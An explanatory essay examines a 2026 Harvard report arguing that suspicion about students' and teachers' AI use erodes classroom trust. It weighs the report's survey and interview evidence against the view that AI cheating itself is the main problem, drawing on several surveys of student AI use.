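# The Harvard report on AI suspicion and trust between students and teachers

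## What the report is and how it was made

Tench, Weinstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* that American schools have focused on students who cheat with AI and overlooked a more important problem, which is that suspicion about who is using AI is eroding the relationship between students and teachers. They think new rules alone will not repair that relationship, and they urge teachers to talk with students about AI rather than try to catch them using it.

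AI here means generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. The report is for teachers in US schools, and three of its five authors founded the Center for Digital Thriving (hereafter the Center), a research group at the Harvard Graduate School of Education. The title comes from sport. Unlike a policy, which is a set of rules, a playbook helps a coach decide what to do next. The authors think AI has pushed teachers into refereeing, and they offer five structured classroom conversations, called plays, to help teachers return to coaching.

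AI was already common in American schools when the report came out. Fortune (2026) reported a College Board estimate that 84% of the high school students surveyed had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. The College Board is the nonprofit that runs the SAT. The figure was 70% in Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era*, a nationally representative survey of more than 1,000 US teens. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is unconnected to the Harvard group, found that 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). School rules lagged behind this use. Only 6% of teachers said their school's AI policy was clear, and half of schools had no AI policy, according to data from Stanford University's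 yearly AI Index cited in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026).

### Authors, money and dates

The Center for Digital Thriving is a small team inside Project Zero, a long-established research group at Harvard's education school. The Center says it exists to help people, especially young people, live well with technology, and it lists "critical optimism" first among its values. Emily Weinstein, a psychologist, is its executive director. Carrie James, a sociologist who also co-directs Project Zero, is managing director, and Beck Tench, a designer and technologist, leads research and design. These three are the report's main authors, and Allison Starks and Sara Konrath have a "with" credit.

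The Susan Crown Exchange and Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's organization, together gave $5.5 million over four years to set up the Center, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Two Big Supporters, a New Research Center Will Help Kids Thrive* (2023). The Center could spend the money on whatever work it chose.

The survey behind the report probably had a different funder, the John Templeton Foundation, a philanthropy with a long-standing interest in character and virtue. The foundation awarded Weinstein and Tench $1,034,494 for a project called IMAGINE (Inspiring Moral AI Guidance In Education). Its project description set out a plan for a national survey of educators, which would feed an analysis of school policies and educators' "pain points", followed by workshops to design classroom resources. Classroom handouts from the Center for Digital Thriving, including *Making AI Pressures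 Visible* (2026), credit a Templeton grant by number. The plan closely matches what the Center went on to do, so it is fairly safe to infer that Templeton also paid for the survey.

The grant's guiding question was how to help schools develop AI policies that foster character, and its stated aim was to produce resources that go beyond academic integrity. So the researchers had already decided to look past cheating before they asked any teachers about it. The claim that cheating is hiding a bigger problem was close to being the project's premise. That doesn't make the findings wrong, since most research starts from a hunch. The Center for Digital Thriving also prints the usual disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the foundation's.

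The researchers surveyed educators in spring 2025. Later that year, the Center released four AI classroom activities, which became, with some repackaging, four of the report's five plays. Student interviews followed in spring 2026, and the report came out that September. Most of the remedy therefore existed before the student interviews that the report uses to describe the problem, and the people who recommend the remedy also designed it.

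News coverage of the report began on September 30, 2026, with Prothero's *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (2026) in Education Week. Lydia Bach, a high school senior, also spoke about the report on the television program Good Morning America. In October, the Harvard Graduate School of Education promoted the Center's tools in its own article, *The AI Cheating Crisis in Schools Isn’t (Only) What You Think* (2026). The magazine Tech & Learning published Ofgang's *3 Ways To Shift AI Mindset From Suspicion to Productivity* (2026), which covered the report, on November 2, and some summaries mistakenly date the report itself to November.

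### The survey

The report's statistics come from a survey of more than 1,000 US public school teachers and principals. The researchers ran it in April and May 2025, according to ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026).

RAND, a nonprofit research organization that keeps standing survey panels of American educators, lists what is almost certainly the same survey under the title *Educator AI Policies and Challenges Survey, Spring 2025*. The entry covers "the Harvard surveys" on school AI policies and on how K–12 teachers and principals view and use AI. The respondents came from two RAND panels, the American Teacher Panel and the American School Leader Panel. The entry doesn't mention the Center or the report, so the match is again an inference, but it is unlikely that another Harvard team surveyed the same two groups on the same subject in the same spring.

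A panel of this kind is a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. RAND picks educators at random from national lists and invites them to join, so people with strong opinions can't sign themselves up as they could for an open web poll. For each survey, it draws a sample from the pool. Some groups are still more likely to answer than others, and statisticians correct for that by weighting the responses. Suppose rural teachers make up 20% of the country's teachers but only 10% of those who reply. Each rural teacher's answer then counts double, and everyone else's counts as 0.89 (80 divided by 90), so that the weighted sample has the same rural share as the country. Analysts do this for several characteristics at once and call the result "nationally representative."

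Weighting can correct only for measured differences. If teachers who have had trouble with AI are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about AI, but are otherwise much like their colleagues, weighting won't correct for it. So it is useful to know the response rate, the share of invited people who answered. The web page summarizing the report includes neither the response rate nor the wording of the questions.

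The survey is a respectable size but not large. RAND (2024) used the same teacher panel to survey 1,020 teachers about AI in fall 2023, so the Harvard team's total, including principals, is in the same range as RAND's count of teachers alone. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and weighting widens that a little. A sample this size is good enough for national percentages but small for comparing, say, English and math teachers, which is one reason RAND used a larger survey in spring 2024 to study how AI use varied by subject.

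The survey's purpose also affects how well it can support the report's claims. RAND's listing describes it as a survey about policies, opinions and use. Before the report appeared, the Center's website advertised a forthcoming "School AI Policy Landscape Study" on what educators thought was missing from school policies and what was working. The report appears to have grown out of that study, and its title still includes the word "policy", but the subject shifted to relationships. A questionnaire designed to map policies may have included few questions about whether teachers trust their students, and it was not sent to any students.

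### The interviews

The report's evidence from students comes from interviews with 31 young people aged 15 to 19. Another 12 interviews were with educators. ABC News dates the student interviews to between April and June 2026, a full school year after the teacher survey. Nothing links the students to the surveyed teachers, so a student's account of feeling distrusted in 2026 can't be matched to a dilemma that a teacher reported in May 2025.

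Interviewing 31 people is a good way to discover that something happens and to hear in detail how it happens. If the researchers had picked their interviewees at random, and one student in ten had been through some experience, the chance that at least one of the 31 had been through it would be about 96%. Some of the students said they had deliberately turned in less than their best work because they feared being falsely accused of using AI. Someone designing a questionnaire in early 2025 might not have thought to ask about that.

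The 31 interviews are nearly useless for estimating how common the behavior is. Even with random selection, if half of the interviewees reported something, the true share among all students could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. Without random selection, there is no way to calculate a range. The interviews also included only young people of high school age or just past it, while the survey went to K–12 teachers, some of whom teach six-year-olds.

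As part of this qualitative work, the authors coined several terms with educators, young people and technologists, and much of the report's argument relies on two of them. "AI-dar" is a person's perceived ability to tell when someone has used AI, so a teacher can have strong AI-dar and still be wrong. "Two-way suspicion" is when two parties each suspect the other of using AI, which erodes trust whether or not either of them did. Tench described the less familiar direction to Ofgang, in which students suspect teachers of using AI to grade papers, plan lessons and write recommendation letters.

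Anyone who adopts the second definition has already accepted that mutual suspicion leads to a loss of trust. The two are separate, and a study could in principle find plenty of suspicion but little loss of trust.

### What 74% is a percentage of

The report found that, among educators who had experienced a dilemma related to AI, 74% of teachers and 69% of principals described something related to cheating. These percentages exclude teachers who had never faced such a dilemma, and in spring 2025 there may have been many of them, particularly in the lower grades.

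Multiplying 74% by the share of teachers who had faced a dilemma gives the figure as a share of all teachers. The summary page doesn't include the share who had faced one, so the table below uses hypothetical values to show how much the result depends on it.

| If this share of educators had met an AI dilemma | Share of all teachers with a cheating-related one | Share of all principals with a cheating-related one |
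|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 14% |
| 40% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 44% | 41% |
| 80% | 59% | 55% |

Most American teachers have faced a cheating dilemma only if at least 68% of them have faced some kind of AI dilemma, which may well be true. But the version of the statistic most likely to be repeated, "three quarters of teachers report AI cheating", would require every teacher in the country to have faced an AI dilemma.

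The 74% covers only teachers who had faced a dilemma, which makes the sample smaller. Its margin of error would be a bit over four points if 400 of the surveyed teachers had faced one, and about six points if 200 had. The difference between teachers and principals may therefore be due to chance. If the figures came from 400 teachers and 150 principals, for example, chance alone could easily produce a five-point gap.

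The summary page says that educators "described something" cheating-related, which suggests that the researchers asked an open question and sorted the answers into categories afterward. If so, the cheating-related category could include a teacher who caught a student with a chatbot's essay, one who had a hunch but no proof, and one who regretted accusing somebody. A high school math teacher quoted in the Center for Digital Thriving's *Agency-Centered AI Literacy* considered a student's AI use to be cheating but had no power to penalize it, which is as much a complaint about school policy as about the student. The 74% therefore measures what educators' dilemmas were about, not how many students cheat.

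The 74% figure is also awkward for the report's purposes. The report presents it as evidence that cheating dominates the conversation, and it does support that, but whether cheating deserves to dominate is a separate question. Someone who thinks cheating is the main problem could cite the same figure, since teachers' trouble with AI was usually about cheating.

The survey was about sixteen months old when the report appeared, and rules on AI in schools have changed since it was conducted. New York City, for instance, suspended generative AI for students through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, as ABC News noted, so answers from spring 2025 can't reflect current conditions for teachers there. Outside researchers can't reanalyze the data, because RAND's listing for the survey reads "No data available". Anyone who wanted to separate elementary from high school teachers, or to check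 how the researchers sorted the dilemmas, would have to ask the Center.

The most serious gap is that the authors' summary has no numerical measure of trust, such as the share of students who think their teachers believe them, or the share of teachers who doubt work they would once have accepted. It also has no earlier measurement to compare with, and a claim that trust is *eroding* needs at least two. The two published percentages count dilemmas. The authors base their claim that suspicion is damaging the relationship between students and teachers on what 43 people told them and on their own reasoning from it.

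## Why the report says suspicion does more harm than cheating

When some students get a chatbot to write their essays and the teacher can't tell who did, the students who wrote their own come under suspicion too. Tench and colleagues think this doubt damages the relationship between students and teachers whether or not a particular student cheated, and this is their main reason for worrying more about suspicion than about cheating.

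Shulman, in *AI is creating a divide between teachers and students*, writes that the bond between teacher and student can determine how much a student learns and whether the student likes school. Glazer (2026), a former high school teacher who now trains teachers at Rowan University, argues that debates about AI and student performance have neglected this bond, and that AI is undoing it.

The report's four main findings are that cheating dominates the conversation about AI, that detection has turned teachers into referees, that students and teachers both lack choice, and that they are losing sight of one another. The report lists these separately, but its argument is strongest when the findings about detection and losing sight of one another form a loop, in which suspicion makes students behave in ways that give teachers more reason to be suspicious.

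### The loop

The loop starts with how teachers get to know students. A teacher who has read a student's essays since September knows that she argues well, rushes her conclusions and has lately got better at using evidence. The teacher also knows what kind of questions she asks, and uses all of this to decide what to teach her next. If a chatbot wrote some of the essays, some of what the teacher believes about her is wrong, and the teacher doesn't know which parts. Tench told ABC News that "teachers can't see their students anymore." Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise says in a tip sheet on AI and schools that teachers lose an accurate way to gauge what students have learned, so they can't support them properly.

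Without those signals, teachers fall back on AI-dar. A teacher reads a paragraph that seems too smooth for the student who handed it in and suspects that AI wrote it, but neither of them can prove whether that's true. The argument depends on this uncertainty, not on how often such hunches are right. Fortune (2025) described the same problem in higher education, where faculty had become more hesitant to point out violations because they didn't want to accuse students unfairly, and students worried that they would have no way to prove their innocence. So a teacher may well keep the hunch private, and then the student never gets a chance to answer it.

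Some students protect themselves by hiding their AI use, even when it might be acceptable. Lydia Bach, the high school senior who discussed the report on television, told ABC News that students learn to feel ashamed of using AI and so hide it from the adults around them. In a classroom handout, the Center for Digital Thriving uses the writer Ethan Mollick's term "secret cyborg" for someone who hides their AI use. The handout lists reasons for the secrecy, including fear of judgment, having nobody to confide in, and a task that feels meaningless. The Center also warns that students who explain why they used AI may have to reveal a learning difference, or that English is not their first language.

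Other students write worse on purpose, so suspicion can lower the quality of work by students who have done nothing wrong. A student at a school called Riverdale described the same habit in Government Technology. The student said that most classmates ran their own writing through AI checkers before handing it in, and that students around the country were avoiding sophisticated sentences and censoring their vocabulary. "Most" is one student's impression, but the account matches what the Harvard interviewees said.

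Weaker or hidden work then gives the teacher even less evidence of what a student can do. If a good writer hands in a deliberately plain essay, the teacher learns nothing true about how well the student writes. The report doesn't state this link, but it follows from the rest, and it means the problems reinforce each other.

Finally, students take their questions to AI instead of their teachers. The report quotes a 16-year-old junior who said, "I don't usually go to my teachers. I kind of just go to Chat." A question shows a teacher what a student has misunderstood, and asking it is one of the few times the two talk alone. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey reported by Government Technology, 56% of students felt less connected to their teachers when using AI, and 52% preferred working with AI to working with a teacher. A teacher who talks with a student less has less context for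 judging the student's next surprisingly good essay. A writer who came under suspicion in a graduate course for writing too well argued in a piece for ASCD, an association for educators, that if teachers don't know their students, uncertainty can become suspicion before anyone has a conversation.

### An illustration

In a made-up example, a sophomore named Ana has never used a chatbot for schoolwork, and her English teacher, Mr. Reed, has 100 students.

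In October Ana hands in an essay on *Macbeth* that is far better than her last one, because she liked the play and gave it a whole weekend. Mr. Reed has good reason to think that about 20 of his 100 essays came from a chatbot. Nearly all of those, say 18, are polished. Of the 80 essays that students wrote themselves, 24 are polished. A chatbot therefore wrote 18 of the 42 polished essays, so if he knows nothing else about a polished essay, the chance that it came from a chatbot is 43%. He asks Ana, a little too casually, whether she had any help. She goes home upset, even though he hasn't accused her of anything.

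To protect herself, Ana uses simpler words in her November essay and leaves in a clumsy paragraph she would normally fix. Mr. Reed asks no questions this time, but the dull essay makes the October one look like a fluke, which adds to the evidence against her.

She has also made things worse for other honest students. If half of the 24 strong, honest writers do what she did, only 12 honest polished essays remain against 18 from a chatbot, and the chance that a chatbot wrote any given polished essay rises to 60%. Honest students who still write as well as they can now look guiltier than before, which gives them a reason to write worse too.

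Students who cheat can adapt too, by asking the chatbot for plainer prose or using one of the tools Brookings mentions that rewrite AI text to sound more human. If half of the 18 polished chatbot essays become plain, the share of polished essays that come from a chatbot drops back to 43%. But 11 of the 79 plain essays now come from a chatbot too. That share is 14%, up from about 3% at the start, so plain writing no longer clears a student of suspicion.

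By January, Ana wants help with her thesis statements. She doesn't ask Mr. Reed, because he might take her question as an admission that she couldn't have written the October essay. Instead, she asks a chatbot to explain them and tells nobody. Ana still hasn't cheated, but she now has something to hide, and Mr. Reed knows her less well than he did in September.

### Pressure to use AI

Students in the Harvard report said they felt pushed to use AI to keep up. The same complaint appears in *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI in academic writing. One participant reasoned that the only person still writing their own work falls behind, because everyone else "just saved four hours." Another had watched classmates hand in unchecked AI text and get higher grades.

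This pressure to use AI conflicts with the fear of being accused of using it. A student who writes very well may attract suspicion, while one who writes at an ordinary level may get a lower grade than a classmate who uses a chatbot. The Center for Digital Thriving's handout covers the pressure to use AI in a variation called "Secret Human," in which students talk about times they used AI but would rather not have.

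Teachers also described a lack of choice. Some said their school's AI policy limited them, whether it encouraged AI or restricted it. A teacher under a ban can't show a class how to use AI well, and a teacher at a school that encourages AI may have to bring it into a course she would rather keep free of it. In a newsletter, the Center for Digital Thriving described educators as having to "referee a game we're all still learning to play." Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark* (2026) described already strained teachers under pressure to use more AI without the policies or support to do it well. Teachers in wealthier schools were more likely to get guidance, and most guidance was informal.

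The Harvard report concludes that educators need agency as well as new rules. That seems right but incomplete, because rules can also provide agency. An educator named Wax, at a junior high school in Louisiana, told Education Week (2026) that clear rules free teachers, because once they know what is acceptable they can decide whether to use AI without asking permission. Since few teachers have a clear AI policy, many may feel stuck because nobody has told them what they are allowed to do. Twelve interviews can't show how common that is compared with being bound by a policy they dislike.

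### The memo from ten teenagers

The Center for Digital Thriving had heard about most of these pressures a year before its 2026 student interviews. Its May 2025 memo, *What Teens Are Saying About AI*, drew on six 45-minute online discussions with ten teen advisers in grades 9 to 12, usually about three at a time with two adults. Half of the memo's ten "insights" are about life outside school, such as asking AI for fashion advice or a medical diagnosis. An organization that connects young people with such projects helped convene the advisers, who came from public, private, charter and homeschool settings but were not a representative sample.

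Their stories are good, but more complicated than the loop. A 17-year-old said that AI eased the pressure in math and science but increased it in English, where so many classmates used AI for their papers that this student felt obliged to write as well as a machine. Another adviser took calculus questions to AI because the teacher lost his temper when students asked him anything. Suspicion played no part in that, so at least some of the drift from teachers to chatbots would happen even in a school where nobody suspected anyone.

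A third adviser described a friend whose essay scored 75% on an AI detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. The friend had written all of it herself, and her teacher believed her, but she still had to rewrite much of it. The essay was for an Advanced Placement course, a college-level class with outside graders, and the adviser thought the teacher was afraid those graders would flag it. The story is secondhand, but it counts against the claim that the relationship matters most, since the student lost work even though her teacher trusted her. Better conversations between them wouldn't have helped, because the threat came from the outside graders.

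The report and the memo also seem to share material. The report quotes a student who began by saying how much it sucks and went on, "I never was going to cheat, but now it feels like I have to." In the memo, an adviser who used to be against AI says that it "kind of sucks" because "I never was going to use AI to cheat," followed by "but now it feels like … I have to do it." Both use the slightly unusual word order "I never was going to". The report's web page gives a school grade for the other three young people it quotes, but calls this one only a "student". The two quotations are very likely the same remark, which someone shortened.

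If so, this quotation doesn't make the memo independent confirmation that students feel this pressure. The 31 young people in the report may also include some of the ten advisers. ABC News wrote that the researchers' interviews with young people included those from April to June 2026, so there may have been earlier ones. If all ten advisers are among the 31, the later interviews added only 21 new people.

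### What the interviews can show

If a student says she wrote a bad essay because she feared an accusation, her account is the best available evidence of her reasons, and a researcher can be fairly confident that suspicion sometimes has this effect. The interviews provide this kind of evidence for most of the steps in the loop. At least one student stopped taking questions to teachers, and several held back their best work.

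The interviews are weaker evidence that the steps follow one another. The loop requires one student's retreat to make a teacher more suspicious, and that teacher's suspicion to make the same student retreat further. Separate interviews with students and educators can't establish that. A researcher would have to follow the same student-teacher pairs through a school year, asking both how much they trusted each other and looking at how the student's writing changed. This plausibly happens in some classrooms, but nobody has observed it.

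It would take a survey to find out how common any of this is, and other researchers have begun to ask suitable questions. In a December 2025 survey of 1,214 people aged 12 to 29 that MeriTalk reported on, older students were more likely than younger ones to worry about being accused of cheating and to believe that their teachers checked for AI. In survey results that Education Week (2025) covered, 71% of teachers said that student AI use had given them the extra burden of working out whether work was a student's own, which fits the report's account. But 55% said that AI had given them more time to interact directly with students, the opposite of what the last step of the loop would suggest. Both could be true if AI saves teachers time on planning but makes their time with students more strained.

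### Whether cheating comes first

The student who never meant to cheat is a problem for the report's argument, because nobody had accused this student of anything. In the memo's longer version, the adviser complains about competing with classmates who cheat with AI and about the fear of "being left behind." This harm to honest students comes directly from cheating, not from suspicion.

Plenty of teachers would go further and say that cheating causes the suspicion. Casey Cuny, who has taught English for 23 years, told Fortune (2025) that cheating was "off the charts" and that teachers have to assume AI was used on anything they send home. On this view, a suspicious teacher is simply well informed. Brookings also says that unauthorized AI use pushes teachers into policing, which takes time away from teaching and hurts their relationships with students. Cheating also starts the trouble in the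 illustration. If a chatbot had written only 10 of Mr. Reed's 100 essays, and the same proportions of each kind were polished, the chance that a chatbot wrote a given polished essay would be 25% at the start instead of 43%.

The report doesn't deny that students cheat. In the headline of its own article, the Harvard Graduate School of Education wrote that the cheating crisis "isn't (only)" what readers might think. The report argues that suspicion does more harm partly because it runs both ways between students and teachers. Cheating may start the process, but it can also draw in an honest student like Ana, and punishing the students who cheated won't get her to ask Mr. Reed questions again. Early evidence gives this some support. When chatbots were still new to schools, a researcher named Lee told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that AI did not seem to have made cheating more frequent,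 though that might change. If suspicion still rose in those years, it was because teachers could no longer tell who was cheating.

One can also accept that cheating comes first and still think the loss of trust is worse. A member of the Brookings research team said in an interview with the Center for Humane Technology that some children had described having AI write their essays, disguising the result with another tool and getting away with it. The same researcher called the decline of trust between students and teachers the most worrying risk the team had found.

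Another possible reply is that cheating results from bad relationships. Challenge Success (2026), an education nonprofit, calls cheating a symptom of deeper problems, including stress, overload and disconnection. If disconnected students cheat more, a teacher who polices harder may end up with more cheating. This is the best reason to put the relationship first, though disconnection is clearly not the only cause. A high school junior named Liang told a reporter, in an article on the National Education Policy Center's site, that students have an incentive "to just get points." Students would still have that incentive if every teacher trusted them.

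A deeper problem is that the report doesn't separate two harms, teachers suspecting students and teachers no longer knowing what students can do. The second can happen without any suspicion. A teacher who trusted everyone and spent the year reading chatbot essays would get along well with the class but be badly mistaken about what it had learned, and some suspicion would help her. Students can also lose out without any teacher noticing. In the Common Sense Media survey, 39% of teens who use AI said they felt they were missing out on learning when they used it to complete assignments. So some of the damage that the report describes as a loss of sight comes from AI use, and a good part of that use is what other people call cheating.

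The report calls suspicion the "more consequential" problem, but it doesn't measure the harm done by either suspicion or cheating. Suppose that 20 students in 100 cheat and the other 80 all suffer from suspicion. Leaving aside any other harms, suspicion does more damage in total if it harms each honest student more than a quarter as much as cheating harms each student who cheats, which is easy to believe. If 50 students cheat, suspicion has to harm each honest student more than cheating harms each cheater, which is much harder to believe. The report's claim is therefore most convincing for a class where few students cheat and the teacher can't tell who they are. A high school freshman quoted in the report said that "it's everybody using AI nowadays." If that is close to the truth, and much of that use is cheating, the case for cheating as the bigger problem gets stronger.

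## The view that cheating is the main problem

Many teachers and some writers on education think the Harvard researchers have the problem backwards. They think AI cheating is common and does real damage, and that teachers are suspicious because they have noticed it. They therefore want schools to enforce their rules, which they believe would leave teachers with less to suspect.

Paige Wyatt, who taught high school English, holds this view. She told Chalkbeat (2026), a news outlet that covers education, that she had paid for AI detectors herself because her students cheated so often. Some were obviously pasting in Google's AI summaries. Her administrators told her plenty about planning lessons with AI but never helped her catch cheaters. "We really need real consequences," she said. She quit in 2025, partly because of AI, and says she might go back if administrators gave her more support.

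### The case for enforcement

Daniel Buck, a former teacher, makes this argument most fully in Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone’s Doing It*. He thinks students cheat because they want good grades, have an easy way to get them and face almost no penalty. JR and George Mooren, brothers at a Wisconsin high school, told him that many of their teachers threaten to give cheaters a zero, but neither had ever seen a teacher do it. Buck would keep the zero for clear cases and add small, predictable penalties, such as docking points from anyone who looks around during a test. He takes the principle from Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought justice worked better when it was "more certain and more mild."

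Buck disagrees with people who treat cheating as a symptom of stress or disconnection. He accepts that students cheat for many reasons, but concludes that schools can't remove all of those reasons and can change the incentives. The Mooren brothers laughed at the idea that stress was to blame. They said there was less cheating in their Advanced Placement classes, where the pressure was greatest. Two brothers are a small sample, but Buck also cites the researcher Donald McCabe, who found that honor codes, consequences and testing conditions mattered more than students' individual traits.

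Buck's main worry is lost learning. Homework is supposed to make students think, so a student who gives it to a chatbot may get full marks and learn nothing. Recent data support him. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill analyzed 3.2 million problems from a decade of student work on ALEKS, an online math platform. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* calls the study one of the largest of its kind. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work on inside the platform. After ChatGPT came out, the time high school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems, according to The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026). If students had become lazier about math in general, they should have spent less time on both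 kinds. The pattern also vanished when students worked under supervision without AI.

The students seem to have learned less too. Their odds of answering the word problems correctly (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) fell by 25% in the years after ChatGPT's release. If students used to get 70% of these problems right, they would now get about 64% right. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported what looks like a larger effect among more than 26,000 Chinese high school students.

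A student whose teacher allows AI on homework could lose just as much by letting the AI do the thinking, so neither result is strictly about cheating. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, makes this point itself and calls outsourcing thought a larger problem than cheating.

City Journal's other argument is about fairness. It treats the pressure to keep up with classmates who cheat as a collective-action problem, in which each student does what makes sense individually and all end up worse off. College students described something similar when Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates, 332 incoming Dartmouth students and 1,003 students at four-year colleges nationwide for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*. A majority thought AI cheating was making graded take-home work less fair, and many felt they had to use AI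 on it to keep up. Talking about trust won't fix that for students who lose marks to classmates who cheat.

Neither Buck nor City Journal writes about trust between students and teachers, but enforcement could plausibly restore some of it. In the made-up example of Mr. Reed's class, if enforcement cut the number of chatbot essays from 20 to 5, the chance that a chatbot wrote a given polished essay would fall from 43% to about 14%. Ana would then have much less reason to write badly on purpose. The enforcement side therefore has an answer to the loop of suspicion, provided that schools can reduce cheating without accusing too many innocent students.

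That condition is hard to meet. Buck concedes that it is "almost impossible" to accuse a student of cheating on a take-home essay with certainty. Teachers who aren't sure a student cheated can't make the penalty certain, so his principle works mainly where they have proof, such as a sample essay they can find online, or where they can watch students work. A mild penalty does less harm to a student who did nothing wrong, but it may also tempt teachers to punish on weaker evidence.

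There is also little evidence that enforcement improves relationships. Buck's closest evidence is a small study by Jarret Dyer, in which college students who took supervised tests were more likely to say that cheating was unacceptable. Buck thinks students took the supervision as a sign that the school was serious. But the finding is about attitudes to cheating, and students can agree that cheating is wrong and still feel that their teachers don't believe them.

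### What states tell schools about cheating

Official guidance offers little help to anyone who wants stricter enforcement. Chalkbeat reviewed state guidance and found that it tends to avoid the subject of cheating and offers few concrete steps to prevent it. The District of Columbia and at least 37 states have issued recommendations on AI, which range from short web pages to a 400-page document from Illinois. These often include only a page or a few paragraphs on academic integrity, with more space given to AI literacy and how AI can save teachers time.

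More than a third of the states warn schools not to rely solely on AI detectors, but many of them offer little besides an acceptable use policy. At least 13 states have passed laws about AI in education, which most often direct state agencies and districts to write guidance. The largest school districts have gone further. Most of the ten biggest have or are developing specific policies against cheating with AI, and half explicitly discourage using detectors.

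Very little of what states tell teachers about AI concerns cheating, which complicates the Harvard report's finding that cheating dominates the conversation. The finding may well hold when teachers talk about their own difficulties. A teacher like Wyatt could fairly object that schools can't have overdone enforcement when so many have barely attempted it.

A dispute in Manassas, Virginia, shows why officials hesitate. Sara Brescia, a school board member, proposed adding AI misuse to the district's code of conduct. Her proposal would have required students to get a teacher's permission to use AI and to cite it, with penalties up to expulsion. She expected an easy vote, but the board rejected the proposal in late July 2026. Lisa Stevens, another member, worried that it would burden teachers without giving them a way to identify AI writing. Brescia is also skeptical of detectors, but she objected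 that the code of conduct "says nothing" about AI.

Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Chalkbeat that learning will stop in many activities if schools leave AI use unchecked, but that no evidence-based policy exists. "Like we're just making stuff up," he said. This lack of evidence applies to tougher penalties as much as to the softer advice that states now give.

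### How many students cheat with AI

The most widely quoted figures are the least useful for this question, because they count any use of AI. The College Board estimated that 84% of U.S. high school students used generative AI in May 2025, up from 79% that January (Adair, Howell and colleagues, 2025, *U.S. High School Students’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*; College Board, 2025, *New Research*). The 84% presumably includes students who once asked a chatbot to explain photosynthesis. In follow-up research from the College Board, only about 60% of students said they used AI for schoolwork "often" or "sometimes." Finding information was more common than getting answers, at 69% and 54% respectively (Klein, 2025, *Teachers Worry AI Will Impede Students’ Critical Thinking Skills*).

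The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, came closer to measuring forbidden use. Brian Fitzpatrick, its national research manager, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,011 current high school students and 1,013 recent graduates. He told Davis (2026), in *Cell Phone Ban in Schools and AI Cheating*, that 26% had used AI for help during a quiz or test. Fordham had published the study by early September, though some accounts date it to November because of coverage such as Modan (2026), in *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours*.

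The 26% figure for using a chatbot in a test is the best single measure of clear-cut cheating, since few teachers allow it. Sampling error alone would change the figure by only about two points either way. But it includes students who did this once as well as those who do it every week, and half of the respondents had already left high school. So it doesn't mean that a quarter of the answers on any given test come from AI.

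Fordham's study, *High Tech, Low Standards*, also found that 22% of respondents used AI every day without a teacher's permission. Davis lists this as misuse during class, but Crump (2026) points out in a summary of the same title that the survey didn't separate lessons from lunch and other breaks. Using AI without permission also doesn't always break a rule, because many teachers have never set one.

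Hess (2026), in *Schools of Distraction*, stresses that 48% of the study's respondents had used AI to solve math problems, 36% to summarize texts so they didn't have to read them, and 29% to write first drafts. Hess concludes that students mostly use AI to avoid the hard parts of learning. But "mostly" is too strong, because half of the respondents had also used AI to explain difficult concepts and 47% to brainstorm, as Crump notes.

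The Common Sense Media survey of summer 2026 distinguishes copying an AI's answer from rewording it. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,017 teens aged 13 to 17 from April 30 to May 14, according to Education Week (2026). Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that among the 70% who used AI for schoolwork, 25% used an answer from it unchanged and 31% rewrote one to sound like themselves. Some teens did both, so the share of all teens who did at least one is somewhere between 22% and 39%. Some of this may have been ungraded practice rather than cheating, but a teacher who had asked for the student's own work would object to most of it.

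RAND's latest student survey is less useful for estimating cheating rates. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on this December 2025 survey, in which older students worried more about accusations. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) reports that the share using AI for homework had reached 62%, up from 48% a few months earlier. This rapid growth covers homework help of every kind, and the sample includes college students and young adults.

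| What respondents reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI for schoolwork | 84% of high school students | Adair and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Use of AI for schoolwork | 70% of teens aged 13 to 17 | Common Sense Media, spring 2026 |
| Having used AI to solve math problems | 48% of students and recent graduates | Fordham, 2026 |
| Having used AI to draft essays or reports | 29% of students and recent graduates | Fordham, 2026 |
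| Having used AI for help during a quiz or test | 26% of students and recent graduates | Fordham, 2026 |
| Daily use of AI at school without permission | 22% of students and recent graduates | Fordham, 2026 |

### What students believe about each other

Students give much higher figures when they describe their classmates. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 US teens and their parents between September 25 and October 9, 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Nearly 60% of the teens said students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often," according to *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026). City Journal opens its case with this poll.

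The poll measured how often teens think cheating happens at their school, not how many students cheat. If five students in a school of a hundred cheated every week and everyone knew it, all hundred could truthfully say that cheating happened often. Education Week reported that teens who used chatbots for their own schoolwork were more likely to think that others cheated. They may know more about how much cheating happens, or they may assume that other people behave as they do.

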